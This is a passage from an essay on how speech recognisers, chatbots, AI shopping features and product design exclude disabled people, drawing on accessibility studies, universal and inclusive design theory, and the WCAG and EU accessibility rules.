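The correct transcript of stuttered speech depends on what it is for. Someone may say "I I want to uhmm go" and mean "I want to go". A person dictating an article wants the clean version, while a speech therapist needs the repetitions. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, tested 11 freely available speech recognisers on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter and scored each system against both kinds of transcript. The lowest error rate was 13.9 per cent against the clean transcripts and 17.2 per cent against the word-for-word ones, each from a different system.

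Their results also help to separate the effects of architecture from those of training data. Some recognisers predict each word partly from the words they have already transcribed, so they tend to leave out repetitions that would be unlikely in a sentence. CTC models process each moment of sound more or less independently and keep the repetitions. Toyin and colleagues report that NVIDIA trained its various recognisers mostly on the same recordings. One NVIDIA model that uses its previous words had an error rate of 23.8 per cent on clean transcripts and 28.3 per cent on word-for-word ones, compared with 27.4 and 17.2 per cent for an NVIDIA CTC model.

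A system's design therefore seems to affect which speakers and purposes it suits, regardless of its training data. One exception is another of NVIDIA's CTC models, which did equally well on both. Whichever design developers choose, the system can turn a stutter into nonsense. One system transcribed "You're you're you're a bully" as "you're bullied", and another transcribed it as "your your bullet".

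Most researchers have used only one kind of transcript, with the stutter either kept or removed, without saying which. Among the recent studies that Toyin and colleagues reviewed, only one had compared recognisers using both. They argue that choosing one without disclosing it builds in a judgment about how a person's speech should appear. Developers who score only against clean transcripts assume, probably correctly for most dictation, that the user wants the stutter removed.

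Average error rates also hide the kinds of errors that speech recognisers make. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) points to studies in which recognisers invented text more often for people who stutter or who have aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. Invented text can be more serious than a wrong word because it attributes to people things they never said. The agenda proposes counting it separately, and notes that datasets often lack the blocks and repetitions of stuttered speech.

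The clearest case of exclusion by architecture involves whispering. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), published in November, tested live dictation with normal and whispered speech. Every system got between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent of words wrong in normal speech, but four of them left out whispered words. The worst result came from OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, in a set-up where a speech detector dropped some of the audio before it reached the recogniser. Its error rate rose from 1.0 per cent for normal speech to 42.9 per cent for whispered speech, and nearly all of the errors were missing words. Another version, RT Whisper, rose only from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent.

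A component that decides what counts as speech, probably added to save computing or to keep out background noise, rejected whispering before it reached the recogniser. Adding whispered speech to the recogniser's training data would not have helped with words that never reached it. People whisper in libraries and next to sleeping babies, and some people with damaged vocal cords can't speak any other way. The test does not show how well the systems would serve people with damaged vocal cords, because a healthy person's whisper may sound different from theirs.

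### Do newer and larger models close the gaps?

People often say the next model will fix problems like these, and for whispering this is largely true. Several current systems, including those from Google, Meta and ElevenLabs, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when people whispered. By September 2025, mild dysarthria was no longer much of an obstacle. Results for severe dysarthria may also have improved since then, because OpenAI and Google have replaced the models tested.

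*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, May 2026) compares 25 systems on 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The error rate was 39.3 per cent for Wav2Vec2, an older recogniser, 14.4 per cent for Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, and 13.4 per cent for the best of the newer systems. Most of the progress had therefore come by the end of 2023.

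Model size made little difference. The best system, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), did slightly better than a related model with 30 billion. In every system, errors rose sharply with the severity of the impairment, most steeply for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

Larger general models have the apparent advantage that they can take in a written description of the speaker. Moure and colleagues gave ten of them the person's diagnosis and, in some versions, a clinician's ratings of their speech. Four models did about as well as before, and five did worse. One of those five writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it wrote so much that it cut the transcript short. The tenth model improved, but only because it had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them until it received some instructions. In two models that the researchers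 examined more closely, another person's diagnosis worked as well as the speaker's own, and unrelated text did almost as much damage.

Moure and colleagues reduced errors by further training Voxtral-Small, a general model with 24 billion parameters, on recordings of people with these conditions. On speakers whose voices it had not encountered, its error rate fell from 13.9 to 6.7 per cent. The error rate of a much smaller model, Gemma-4-E2B, fell from 30.2 to 20.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that general models do badly on such speech because their training data contained too little of it, not because of a fundamental limitation.

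In this experiment the researchers changed the data and kept the model, which the studies of disabled characters in stories did not do. The result strongly supports Tali Otmani's first level, at least for speech. It also qualifies the reply about newer models. A newer model will probably close the gap if its makers have collected the missing recordings, but there is little reason to expect them to do so by accident. Somebody had to find and record all 959 speakers in the collection used here, the Speech Accessibility Project, and speaking for long enough to be useful can be tiring for them.

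Extra training of this kind need not make a model worse for the majority. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) describes further training of Whisper on Indonesian speech with artificially added stuttering. The version trained only on stuttered speech made the fewest errors on both stuttered and fluent recordings. Part of the gain on fluent speech probably came from the additional Indonesian, and artificial stuttering may be easier to recognise than real stuttering. But there was no sign of the trade-off in the worked example, where B could gain only if A lost. A recogniser can detect a stutter from the sound itself, so it doesn't have to settle on one answer for both groups.

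## The assumed user in AI interfaces

Tali Otmani sees an AI model's interface as the third level at which disabled students are excluded. Other researchers have tested chatbots, often with blind people, and their results show more precisely what these interfaces require of users.

### What a chat box requires

A chat box is only a text field with a button beside it, but the user has to find the field, put a need into written words, see or hear the reply, judge whether it is right and notice when something has gone wrong. People also need some idea of what they could ask for, because a chat box lists almost nothing, whereas a ticket machine lists its fares.

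For *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 blind people who used chatbots and online forums to solve computer problems. Eleven had trouble working out how to phrase a question, because a small change in wording could produce a very different answer. Seven were tired of describing their screen reader, operating system and browser at the start of every conversation. One who forgot to mention Windows got instructions for a Mac. Even when people said they were blind, chatbots told them to look at a screenshot or "click the green button".

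Mistakes also cause more trouble for blind users. If a chatbot invents a menu option, a sighted person can see that it isn't there, while a blind person has to go through the menus item by item before concluding that the instructions were wrong. One participant refused to follow advice to reset a program because that could have erased the settings that made it usable.

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind or low-vision people for *More Than Just Access*. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. People mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes mistakes harder to catch when they most need help. Participants preferred to ask a human about medical and financial matters. That rule is sensible, but it works only if they can tell in advance which questions will turn out to be serious.

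Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 American adults with a range of disabilities, three of them deaf or hard of hearing. One of the three had never mentioned their hearing loss to a chatbot, because it made no difference in a typed conversation. When another participant, who has an anxiety disorder, asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit them, it advised them to learn to handle feedback better. The advice was relevant, but it assumed that the user finds criticism merely unpleasant.

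People who are new to chatbots may get stuck sooner. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (2025), Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna point out that Gemini labelled its text field "Enter a prompt here", and that beginners may not know what a prompt is. Someone who reads and writes with difficulty can speak and listen instead, but then depends on speech recognition and has to remember long answers they can't easily reread.

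### Chatbots and screen readers

A screen reader reads a page aloud, or sends it to a braille display, one item at a time. It can announce only what the page's code describes. A sighted user can tell that a chatbot has finished a reply because the text stops moving, but a screen-reader user finds out only if the developers have programmed the page to announce it.

Leporini and colleagues had five accessibility experts, three of them blind, examine four chatbots. The experts judged all four usable, but each chatbot made some ordinary step difficult.

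| Chatbot | While it writes | When the reply is ready | Finding a reply again | Copying a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Announces that it is generating a response | Screen reader reads it out | Headings such as "ChatGPT said" | Button doesn't identify the reply |
| Copilot | Silence | Screen reader reads it out | Headings such as "Copilot said" | Button doesn't identify the reply |
| Gemini | Announces that it is typing | Announces a reply, which the user must then find | Headings containing each question | Button hidden in a "More options" menu |
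| Perplexity | Sometimes announces "Pending" | User must find the reply | No headings, so users search for the word "Response" | Button doesn't identify the reply |

The blind experts had each used screen readers for more than twenty years, so a beginner would probably have had more trouble.

Automatic checks missed much of this. Lighthouse, a Google program that scores web pages, gave all four chatbots more than 90 per cent for accessibility. *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (Rajmohan, Desai and Das, 2025) reports a similar gap across 106 chatbots from areas such as banking, health care and education. Their average Lighthouse score for accessibility was 87 out of 100, yet more than 80 per cent had at least one critical fault. A page can pass nearly every check and still trap keyboard users in a pop-up window.

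More recent reports come from individual users. In March 2026, wiscer tested Claude's website with NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, in *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai*. The site did not announce finished replies, and the people most likely to need the list of keyboard shortcuts could not reach it. wiscer makes a browser add-on that addresses such faults, so the report calls for some caution, but a blind commenter described similar trouble and had written a script to work around it. wiscer also found the Gemini and Grok sites usable, but with extra effort and guesswork, in *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on Gemini* (2026) and *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on Grok* (2026).

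Two months later, the host of the podcast *That Real Blind Tech Show* (2026) compared chatbots on a Mac with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. He gave the Claude and Gemini websites an A, Gemini's desktop app a C and ChatGPT a D minus. These are one person's grades, but they suggest a site can be awkward with one screen reader and pleasant with another.

In 2025, ChatGPT was among the better of the four at announcing replies. In July 2026, Darren12, a paying customer, started a thread on a forum for blind users titled *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*. Darren12 reported that NVDA, a screen reader, could no longer reliably select functions such as Deep Research and Agent Mode, and that pressing Enter often switched on the microphone instead. Others confirmed the problem. Simulating a mouse click helped some of them on the website, but not in the Windows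 program.

The people Dey and colleagues interviewed said that accessibility had improved a great deal over the years. That is compatible with these complaints if most updates help but any one of them can break something. A test from last year is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot works today, and companies would have to repeat the test with each release.

The remedies are fairly simple. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) tested its own chat window with a blind co-author. The window announces when the AI is working, reads out each new reply, puts a heading on every message and labels every control.

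### AI in online shops

Puri and Dixon (2026), in *Designing AI for Real Users*, argue that the AI features of online shops assume an "ideal user body and mind". Their ideal user is close to the universal user, a person who sees well, reacts quickly and knows web conventions that nobody at the shop has written down. The term doesn't refer to a customer who behaves as the shop would like.

One of Puri and Dixon's examples is virtual try-on, in which a shop's software shows glasses or clothes on a picture of the customer. It helps people who can't easily get to a shop, but the result is an image, which a blind customer can't see. Puri and Dixon note that AI could also describe the fit and colour in words.

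Their second example is personalised ranking. Shops reorder products for each customer and use badges and colours to mark some as "recommended" or "limited time". If the page's code doesn't pass these labels to a screen reader, a blind customer hears the products in an order chosen to sell them, with no sign that it was. Puri and Dixon say a nudge then becomes "a command by default". That seems too strong, because the customer can still listen to the rest of the list, though doing so takes much longer than glancing down a page.

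The third example, the customer service chatbot, matters most. When a shop handles returns and complaints through a chatbot with unlabelled buttons, a customer who can't use it may lose a refund the shop owes them. A clearly labelled way to reach staff would solve most of this problem.

Puri and Dixon blame how shops buy and judge these features more than the technology itself. Shops measure success by clicks and sales, which mostly reflect the majority of customers, as average error does when developers train a model. They install vendors' ready-made modules unchanged, though accessibility features are often optional, and their contracts rarely require that disabled people can use the result. They also copy badges and endless scrolling from larger platforms without checking whom these suit.

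The paper argues that this excludes people, but it contains no count of shops, customers or failed purchases. It is a commentary that draws on earlier audits and on a seminar about sight loss that Dixon gave in 2025. Both authors work for Intertek, which sells testing and certification, and their proposed remedy is more testing, which they call "front-end assurance". Their explanation is still plausible, but it needs to be tested. One way would be to compare shops whose contracts require accessible modules with similar shops whose contracts don't. The wording of the contracts would matter too. The average chatbot that Rajmohan and colleagues tested would have met a requirement for a Lighthouse score of 85, but most of their chatbots had critical faults.

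### Interfaces that adapt

A ticket machine has one height and one time-out for everybody, but an AI model can explain a fare in Polish to one passenger and in very short sentences to the next. If a product can adapt to each person, its designers may not need to assume any particular user. This is a better defence of AI interfaces than the promise that the next model will fix things, because on this view there doesn't have to be a norm.

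Good evidence shows that AI has improved access. Dey and colleagues' participants used it to read documents and identify objects, and they felt more independent because they had to ask family and friends for help less often. Six of the twelve people Taheri and colleagues interviewed found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell a person. Taxi drivers had cancelled on one of them after learning that their passenger was blind. Since May 2025, Google has built Gemini into TalkBack, Android's screen reader, to describe what is on the screen.

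These studies mostly recruited people for whom the technology already worked. Dey and colleagues chose their 19 participants from 33 volunteers based on their experience with AI and how often they used it. Such a sample leaves out people who gave up on the technology early.

AI can also adapt an existing website for the person using it. *Coral* (2026) describes a browser add-on that tells screen-reader users, in a sentence or so, what has changed on a page. Eight blind or low-vision people tried it. It helped them know what to expect and spend less time checking whether a click had worked. But some of its explanations were irrelevant or inaccurate, and its speech did not always work well with the screen reader's.

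A model could build a new interface for each person, such as a timetable in large type with three buttons. That would suit someone who can describe what they need. But blind users often rely on remembering where things are, so a page that rearranges itself could be harder for them to use than a mediocre page that never changes. The companies also don't promise that what their models produce will be accessible. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) found no public accessibility report for ChatGPT. The reports for Gemini's website and one of Claude's iPhone apps covered only the companies' own interfaces, not the documents or slides that people ask the models to make.

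### What the assistant has to know

Until an AI assistant knows something about a new user, it has to treat them as some typical person. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports on blind people who used a version of ChatGPT that comments on what a phone's camera shows. ChatGPT often responded as if they could see, and several learned to coach it. This may have improved since then. A blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study said it had become much less necessary to explain why they needed something described.

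People usually have to volunteer such information, because the assistant doesn't ask. Six participants in Taheri and colleagues' study first described giving the assistant an instruction rather than naming a condition. One tells it to leave out asterisks, which a screen reader would read aloud. Giving such instructions is still work that other users don't have to do, and it is slow for anyone who types with difficulty.

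When a person tells a chatbot about a disability, they are also telling the company that runs it. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60 per cent of respondents would rather have an AI tool than a person read a sensitive document to them, provided that the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled respondents would prefer the tool if the images went to a technology company. One blind participant could be careful about privacy because they had a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service. People without such help may have to choose between keeping their privacy and getting an answer.

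Assistants with a memory spare people from repeating themselves, and seven of the twelve participants welcomed this. But an assistant may bring up what it remembers at the wrong time. After one person mentioned that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning, their assistant ended each reminder to drink water with advice to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when none were there. Another assistant confused a user with one of the user's clients. One had a record that a participant had muscular dystrophy but still suggested a walk when they felt unwell.

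The profile an assistant remembers is also a representation of the user, and it can mislead the assistant just as a designer's picture of the user can mislead a design team. People can correct the profile only if they know it exists. One participant in their sixties or seventies learned only during the interview that assistants remember things. In another study that Taheri and colleagues cite, ChatGPT itself had created 96 per cent of the 2,050 memories stored for 80 users.

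The interviewer suggested a control on each message to set whether the assistant should remember it. Four of the eight people who discussed this didn't want it, and one explained that they could not know in advance when a fact would matter. Another participant wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was using and why. That seems more practical, because people can usually tell that a fact is out of place when they see it used.

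### Wrong guesses

When a user discloses a disability, an AI assistant may draw the wrong conclusions from it. For *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five freely available models 500 questions from ten subjects. They asked each question once on its own and once with each of 26 disclosures, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility", which produced 65,000 pairs of answers. Some disclosures were a single sentence, and others were part of an earlier request for help.

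In one case, a user asked a model how to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. The model gave the full derivation when it had no information about the user. When the user had first asked about screen reader settings, it left out all the mathematics and compared options to insurance. Screen readers can read properly coded formulas, so blindness was no reason to omit them. By contrast, an answer about blood-pressure drugs hardly changed for someone who controlled their computer by voice.

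On average, disclosure lowered the reading level of the answers by 0.86 of an American school grade, from 12.7. One hundred people with relevant knowledge made 300 comparisons and preferred the answer without disclosure 82.4 per cent of the time. The index of lost content, on which Upadhyay and colleagues put more weight, is less convincing because it includes losses but not gains. If disclosure made no difference, but by chance half of the second answers contained 20 per cent fewer formulas than the first answers and half contained 20 per cent more, the index would still show an average loss of 10 per cent. Comparing two answers given without disclosure would have shown how much of the score was due to chance.

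The longer disclosures also add a message before the question, while the undisclosed version has none, so some of the simplification may come from the chatty start of the conversation. Opening the undisclosed version with an unrelated message, such as a question about train times, would have tested this. The researchers also tried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only on prompts that had already produced large differences, and the companies behind these models have since released newer ones. The effect is probably real but modest on average, and occasionally severe in technical subjects.

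*Who's Asking?* (2025) also reports that mentioning a disability in a question led models to make biased guesses about the user. In *AccessEval* (2025), answers to questions that mentioned a hearing impairment were 67 per cent more negative in tone than answers to neutral versions. That figure may overstate the problem, since a program that scores tone can count a word like "loss" as negative even in a helpful answer.

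An assistant can also guess wrong about users without relying on a stereotype. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 users are blind and 60 of them mention a screen reader. If 1 per cent of the other 9,900 also mention one, perhaps because they build websites, that adds 99 people. An assistant that treated everyone who mentioned a screen reader as blind would be wrong about 99 of 159 people, or 62 per cent, and would still miss 40 blind users.

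Asking users about themselves would be more accurate, but one of Taheri and colleagues' participants was uncomfortable with questions that would build a profile of them. The assistant could instead ask what the user wants in the answer, such as keyboard commands. Taheri and colleagues similarly recommend that assistants act on the needs people state and treat a diagnosis with caution, because people with the same condition differ.

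### Price and agents

Users have to pay for some kinds of adaptation. One blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study had a free service that "always forgets" and borrowed a sibling's paid account. A participant in Kodandaram and colleagues' study, who had no access to a version with memory, had to explain their set-up from the beginning each time. If a product needs memory to fit a disabled person, charging for memory makes them pay for a fit that other users get free.

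Agents could make the biggest difference, because they operate websites on a person's behalf. A customer could ask OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse to return a pair of shoes instead of using the shop's website themselves. But agents, too, can be expensive. In December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. That is $240 a year for someone who needs an agent to use shopping websites that other people can use for free.

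A blind person can benefit from an agent only if they can operate it. Darren12 could not select Agent Mode, the part of ChatGPT meant to carry out such tasks. In *Accessible AI agent* (2026), Shah asked other NVDA users which agents worked for them, and one described a brief and discouraging evening with Google's Antigravity. These are only two people's experiences, so they are weak evidence of how accessible agents are in general.

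Even if the agent works, its user has to know whether it did the right thing. Someone who turned to an agent because they couldn't use a shop's website may not be able to check the order there either. A confirmation e-mail would help if it came from the shop rather than the agent.

Agents also need websites to let them in, and the picture puzzles that keep out blind visitors may keep out their agents as well. Shops have a commercial reason to block agents, which may ignore badges and the order the shop chose for its products. Puri and Dixon also worry that services that help blind people use inaccessible shops could become a substitute for fixing the shops. If a shop relies on agents to serve its disabled customers and later blocks the agents, those customers are left with pages they can't use.

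## Universal design, inclusive design and accessibility rules

Universal design tries to widen the range of people who can use something without adapting it, while the "universal user" is a narrow picture of a person that designers mistake for everybody. The two terms have nearly opposite meanings despite their similar names. A project can involve both, because a team may sincerely try to include more people and not notice whom it still excludes.

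### Universal design

Ronald Mace, an American architect who had used a wheelchair since a childhood illness, coined the term "universal design". He wanted people of any age or ability to be able to use the same buildings and products, as far as possible. Barrier-free building already existed, but it often meant adding a ramp at the back, which is unnecessary if the main entrance has no steps.

In 1997 Mace and nine other designers and researchers published seven principles through his centre at North Carolina State University.

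| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Equitable use | An automatic door that everybody enters by |
| Flexibility in use | Scissors that work in either hand |
| Simple and intuitive use | Assembly instructions that rely on drawings |
| Perceptible information | A thermostat with a display, clicks and raised marks |
| Tolerance for error | An "undo" command |
| Low physical effort | A lever handle that a person can push down with an elbow |
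| Size and space for approach and use | A wide gate at a station |

The principles make a good checklist for designers who already have a variety of users in mind. They help less if the team is picturing the universal user, because people differ in what they find simple. Joost Flint thought the basics of De Digitale Stad were fairly easy for anyone who had worked with a computer, so he could have sincerely judged the system simple to use. The group also noted that the principles deal only with usability and left economic, cultural and gender concerns to designers as separate matters, so a ticket machine could follow all seven principles and still refuse cash.

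Aimi Hamraie, a historian of disability and design, examined who counts as "all" in *Building Access* (2017). Much of the research behind the first American standard for barrier-free buildings, published in 1961, came from the University of Illinois, where Timothy Nugent ran a programme for disabled students, many of them veterans at first. Nugent wanted his students to live and work independently. Hamraie argues that such work was based on a particular kind of disabled person, usually white and on the way to a productive job. For example, a ramp that suits a student with strong arms may be too steep for an old man whose wife pushes his wheelchair.

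Hamraie also distrusts the claim that universal design is just good design for everyone, because it can leave disabled people out of the account, even though their campaigns won many of the changes. The omission can lead to worse designs. An architect who thinks of a ramp as something for prams and suitcases may not notice that it is too steep for wheelchairs, since people with suitcases won't complain.

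### What inclusive design changes

Inclusive design means finding the people a product excludes, working with them, and then changing the product or offering several ways to use it. In practice it overlaps a good deal with universal design. The main difference is that universal design describes the result, preferably one version for everyone, while inclusive design describes a way of working and accepts several versions.

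A rail company that worked this way would begin by writing down the assumptions built into its ticket machine, including those in bought-in parts such as the payment page. The list might say that every passenger can read four-millimetre type, reach 1.4 metres, finish each screen in thirty seconds, pay by card and understand the term "off-peak". Anybody in the company could then object to a particular assumption, such as card payment. The GenderMag method does something similar for software, using written personas.

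The company would then look for people who don't fit the description. It should ask in the ticket office queue, at adult reading classes and at clubs for blind people, and find a few former passengers who now drive, because the people it meets at the machine will mostly be able to use it.

Some of the problems a transport operator finds will call for a different ticket machine, and others for another way to buy a ticket, such as a telephone line or a staffed window. These alternatives have to sell the same tickets at the same prices. If the cheapest fares are only on the app, passengers who can't use it have to pay more.

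Finally, the company would report results by group. Suppose 200 people try the new machine, ten of whom have poor eyesight. If 186 of the other 190 succeed but only four of the ten do, the overall success rate is 95 per cent, while the rate for people with poor sight is 40 per cent. Ten people are too few to measure that second rate well, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. To get fifty people with poor sight by recruiting at random, the company would need about 1,000 participants. Recruiting them deliberately and then reporting their results separately would be much cheaper.

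### Counting the people a product excludes

Adding up the people excluded by each demand a product makes gives too high a total when some people are excluded by more than one. Suppose 5 per cent of adults cannot read a machine's screen and 4 per cent cannot press its small buttons, including 2 per cent who can do neither. The sum of 9 per cent counts that 2 per cent twice, so the machine excludes 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 per cent of adults.

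The overlap also limits what each improvement achieves on its own. Among 1,000 adults, 30 fail only on the screen, 20 fail only on the buttons and 20 fail on both, so fixing just the screen or just the buttons would still exclude the last 20.

| Change to the machine | Adults still excluded | Adults newly included | Cost per person included, at £30,000 a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | |
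| It reads the screen aloud | 40 | 30 | £1,000 |
| It has larger buttons | 50 | 20 | £1,500 |
| Both | 0 | 70 | £857 |

Separately, the two changes include a total of 50 people, but together they include 70, because 20 people need both. A manager who assesses each change on its own will therefore undervalue doing both, which in this case also costs the least per person.

The exclusion calculator from Cambridge University's Engineering Design Centre handles overlaps by checking people one at a time. Goodman-Deane, Waller and colleagues explain in *Estimating Exclusion* that an assessor breaks the use of a product into tasks and rates how much each one demands of sight, hearing, thinking, hands, reach and movement. The assessor does this by comparing the tasks with everyday actions. Lifting a telephone receiver, for instance, is about as hard as picking up a mug and easier than picking up a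 bag of potatoes. The software then checks which of 7,168 people in a government survey could meet all the demands, and scales the result up to the adult population of Britain.

In their telephone example, the demand on the hands excluded about 1.8 million adults, but removing it would have enabled only about 1.3 million of them to use the telephone. Its other demands would still have excluded the remaining half a million. Separate statistics on eyesight and on hands could not have shown this, because they don't count the people who have trouble with both.

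The survey was designed to help plan welfare, so it originally scored people by how much a difficulty reduced their quality of life, which is a poor guide to whether they can press a button. The Cambridge group used the survey answers to work out what each person could do. It had to fill gaps because the interviewers had skipped questions with obvious answers, such as whether someone who could not walk at all could walk one step. The group also checked whether assessors would classify tasks in the same way. Forty people sorted 19 actions by the type of sight or hand movement involved, and more than half of them agreed on 17 of the actions. This is encouraging, but they had only three options, and the result doesn't show that they would agree on how hard each action is.

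The survey dates from 1996 and 1997, so it predates the smartphone, and the population has aged since. According to Waller et al. (2013), it was still the latest British dataset to cover every relevant kind of ability loss. The calculator counts only people who cannot perform a task, so it misses those who manage with difficulty, as well as anyone stopped by the lack of a bank card or by the language on the screen. Goodman-Deane and colleagues recommend combining it with trials and expert reviews. The calculator is probably most useful for comparing possible improvements, because the comparison depends less on the exact totals.

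### Solving for one person, or letting people lead

Microsoft's *Inclusive* toolkit of 2016 recommends that designers "solve for one, extend to many". They might start with a person who has one arm and then consider someone with an arm in plaster or a parent holding a baby. According to the toolkit, 26,000 Americans lose an arm or hand each year, but designers reach more than 20 million people if they include those with temporary and situational difficulties.

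Comparing a parent holding a baby with a one-armed player helps persuade managers, but the two have different problems. The parent can put the baby down. A pause button would help the parent a lot and the one-armed player hardly at all, yet the parent would still count towards the 20 million.

The slogan also makes the case for a change depend on how many other people want it. Many hearing people use captions on trains and in noisy bars, but hardly any want a sign-language interpreter in the corner of the screen. Some deaf people need an interpreter because they grew up signing and read captions as a second language.

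In *Design Justice* (2020), the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock asks instead who runs a design project and who benefits from it. The book opens at an airport body scanner. An officer presses a button for male or female, and the software compares the traveller's body with a standard for that sex. Costanza-Chock, who is trans and non-binary, expects an alarm and a search whichever button the officer chooses. A more accurate sensor would not help, because the software would still compare the body with one of the two standards. Costanza-Chock wants the communities harmed by such designs to lead the design work and share in its benefits.

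At the railway station, a company following Microsoft's method would invite a blind passenger to advise, add speech to the ticket machine and find that some tourists like it too. Under design justice, an organisation of blind passengers would help to write the brief, and might say that its members want the ticket office to stay open, which someone hired to improve the machine probably could not suggest.

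Community leadership is difficult because communities disagree, their most active members may not be typical, and a national railway serves thousands of communities. Somebody also has to decide who leads, and in practice this is often whoever is paying. Community leadership seems most worth the effort where people have no alternative, as with border checks and benefits. For an optional product that is easy to change, solving for one person at a time is probably good enough, as long as the designers don't drop the needs that nobody else shares.

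Advocates of both universal and inclusive design often say that such changes help everyone. Their standard example is the lowered kerb. Angela Glover Blackwell's essay "The Curb-Cut Effect" (2017) cites a study at a Florida shopping mall in which nine out of ten pedestrians with nothing to push or carry went out of their way to use one. Those pedestrians liked the lowered kerb, but some blind pedestrians are worse off without a kerb edge.

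Morton Ann Gernsbacher's review *Video Captions Benefit Everyone* (2015) cites more than a hundred studies in which captions improved people's attention, memory or understanding. But in 2001 the psychologist Richard Mayer and two colleagues found that students learned less from a narrated animation when the same words also appeared on the screen, presumably because they couldn't read and watch at once. Viewers can avoid this problem by switching captions off.

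Schmutz, Sonderegger and Sauer (2016) asked 61 people without disabilities to carry out tasks on versions of a website that met accessibility guidelines to different degrees. Participants did best on the most accessible version and rated it more highly. This was a small study of one site, but it is evidence against the common fear that accessible pages are worse for everybody else. Benefits for the majority are common but not guaranteed, and a case for inclusion that rests on them is weakened whenever they don't appear. The argument from fairness does not depend on them.

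### Participation, paid and simulated

It is easy to consult people badly. Suppose a rail company orders 400 machines and, two weeks before they arrive, invites a wheelchair user to try one. She says the screen is too high. The company thanks her and prints her photograph in its annual report, but does not change the machines. In her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein used the word "tokenism" for cases where people may speak but have no power to make anyone act on what they say. The company could have avoided this by asking before it placed the order, or at least by making the order conditional on her approval.

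Participation is also work. Sloane, Moss and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that people already contribute to AI systems without being paid or even knowing it, for example when their clicks become training data. Disabled testers often receive a voucher while everyone else in the room earns a salary. A flat fee can also be unfair, because a task that takes a sighted tester twenty minutes may take a screen-reader user an hour. The forum users who tracked down the problems ChatGPT had with screen readers were doing skilled, unpaid quality control for OpenAI, and at least one of them was a paying customer.

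Some companies now ask a language model to play the user instead. In the most encouraging test, from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model then predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. But this method requires interviewing people first, and a company won't interview people it has never thought of.

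*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results. Peng and colleagues built simulated versions of members of an American survey panel from extensive information about each, then compared the simulations with the real people in 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was only about 0.2. The simulations also varied less than the people did, and they worked better for people with more education and higher incomes. If that holds generally, simulated users are least reliable for representing the people a product is most likely to exclude.

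Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models tended to sound like outsiders describing it, and their answers varied too little. Both faults could come from how the models are trained. Sighted people write much of the text about blindness, and training favours the most likely continuation. If 70 per cent of blind passengers want speech and 30 per cent want braille, a model that always gives its most likely answer will simulate a hundred passengers who all want speech.

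Companies have since released better models, which may imitate people more closely. However, these tests mostly compared answers to questions, which is easier than predicting where someone will get stuck on a real machine. Simulated users seem most useful for finding faults that a designer can then check, such as a button with no label. Even if a hundred of them report no problems, that is weak evidence that real people will have none.

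### The legal minimum

Companies can ignore advice on inclusive design, but in many places the law requires them to meet a minimum standard of accessibility. Most of these laws are based on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of testable criteria published by the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. The criteria have three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually require AA. At that level, ordinary text must have a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, and since version 2.1 (2018), screen readers must be able to announce status messages. Several chatbots did not alert screen reader users when a reply was ready, so they would probably have failed this requirement.

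Version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, published in 2023, added a minimum size for buttons and limits on logins that make people memorise things or solve puzzles. It still allows picture puzzles if the website also offers a test that uses another sense, such as hearing. This leaves out people who are both deaf and blind.

The European Accessibility Act, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), has applied since 28 June 2025 to certain products and services sold to consumers, including computers, phones, e-books, online shops, banking and ticket machines. It would improve the ticket machine on the platform a good deal. New machines must be able to speak, accept the passenger's own headphones and let people ask for more time. They must not depend on colour alone or require a long reach. People must be able to turn on an accessibility feature without needing it to be on already, which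 deals with the problem of settings that their intended users can't find. The machine must also protect the privacy of anyone using these features, so a blind woman should no longer have to tell a stranger her PIN.

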